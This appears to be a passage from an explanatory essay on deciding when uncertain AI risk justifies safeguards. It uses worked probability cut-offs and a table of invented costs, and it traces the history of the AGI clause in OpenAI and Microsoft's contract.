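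According to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, AISI thought the models' behaviour supported OpenAI's Critical rating. Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, avoided treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he still urged organisations to reassess their defences. His advice did not require such proof, because checking defences is a small burden compared with a successful attack.

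### Whether "cannot rule out" justifies anything

If being unable to rule out danger were enough reason to act, every system would need every safeguard, even a pocket calculator, because nobody can be certain that it will never be dangerous. The decision rule seems to have the same problem when the possible disaster is large enough. If failing to act did a million times as much harm as acting needlessly, the cut-off would be about one in a million, and even a fail on the invented test would not bring the probability below it.

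"Cannot rule out" should mean that the probability that a system has crossed the threshold is above the cut-off. A company that uses the phrase should therefore give a rough probability and say how bad it thinks a missed crossing and a false alarm would each be, so that others can disagree with its figures. If a missed crossing is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 2%. The probability for a calculator is far below that, and the probability for a system that has failed a good test can be too.

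The calculation should also include the harm done by needless safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits on Astra would also stop some businesses and public agencies from using it to fix their own security weaknesses. If criminals get similar tools elsewhere, those limits could make attacks more likely to succeed. Someone who estimates the harm of inaction at a million should check whether the safeguards might do harm on a similar scale.

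Nor does a company have to choose between doing nothing and doing everything. Each measure has its own cut-off, which depends on what it costs and how much harm it would prevent beyond the cheaper ones. With invented figures:

| Measure | Cost if needless | Further harm prevented if needed | Cut-off | After a fail (0.8%) | After a pass (26%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 0.02 | 5 | 0.4% | Yes | Yes |
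| Safeguards on release | 1 | 50 | 2% | No | Yes |
| Halting all work | 20 | 20 | 50% | No | No |

So a 26% chance can justify safeguards without justifying a halt. OpenAI took roughly this approach in August, when it paused only the work that didn't meet its new requirements.

This reply leaves a difficulty when the possible harm is enormous and the probability is tiny. The cut-off then depends on numbers that nobody can estimate well, and a person can reach almost any conclusion by adjusting them. The rule is most useful when people have some basis for the probability, such as results from tests that have caught similar systems before. Stating in advance what result would end a precaution also helps, because otherwise a company may keep unnecessary safeguards or quietly drop ones it still needs.

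### The contract that depended on AGI

For years, OpenAI's business with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 in return for the right to sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's public statements and press reports.

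OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable ...", a standard that is hard to apply in a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure, but a very successful narrow product might earn that much, and an AGI with cheap competitors might not.

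It was up to OpenAI to declare AGI, although it stood to gain from doing so. Under a new agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Less would also depend on the verdict, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But its exclusive rights would last only until AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with it until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on the panel's verdict or after 2030, whichever came first.

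Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. The panel had not announced a verdict by then. When Greg Brockman told reporters in September that he thought AGI had arrived, his remark did not affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel.

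A panel can decide whether a system counts as AGI under a contract even when the term has no exact meaning. But if the system meets some reasonable definitions of AGI and not others, the experts would be choosing a definition as well as weighing evidence. That choice might have been worth billions of dollars to one side. A mistake in either direction would have moved money from one company to the other. If both mistakes are equally costly, the cut-off is a 50% probability that the system is AGI, so neither company could ask the panel to err on the side of caution, which a safety policy can require.

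Courts can apply vague words that are common in contracts, such as "reasonable", because judges have centuries of earlier cases to compare and can often award part of what someone asks for. Nobody has ruled on a case of AGI, and the AGI clause in OpenAI and Microsoft's contract made large rights depend on a single yes or no. Companies that want their rights to change as AI improves could have them change in several small steps, each tied to something they can measure. OpenAI and Microsoft chose dates and a limit on payments, which they can apply without deciding what AGI is.
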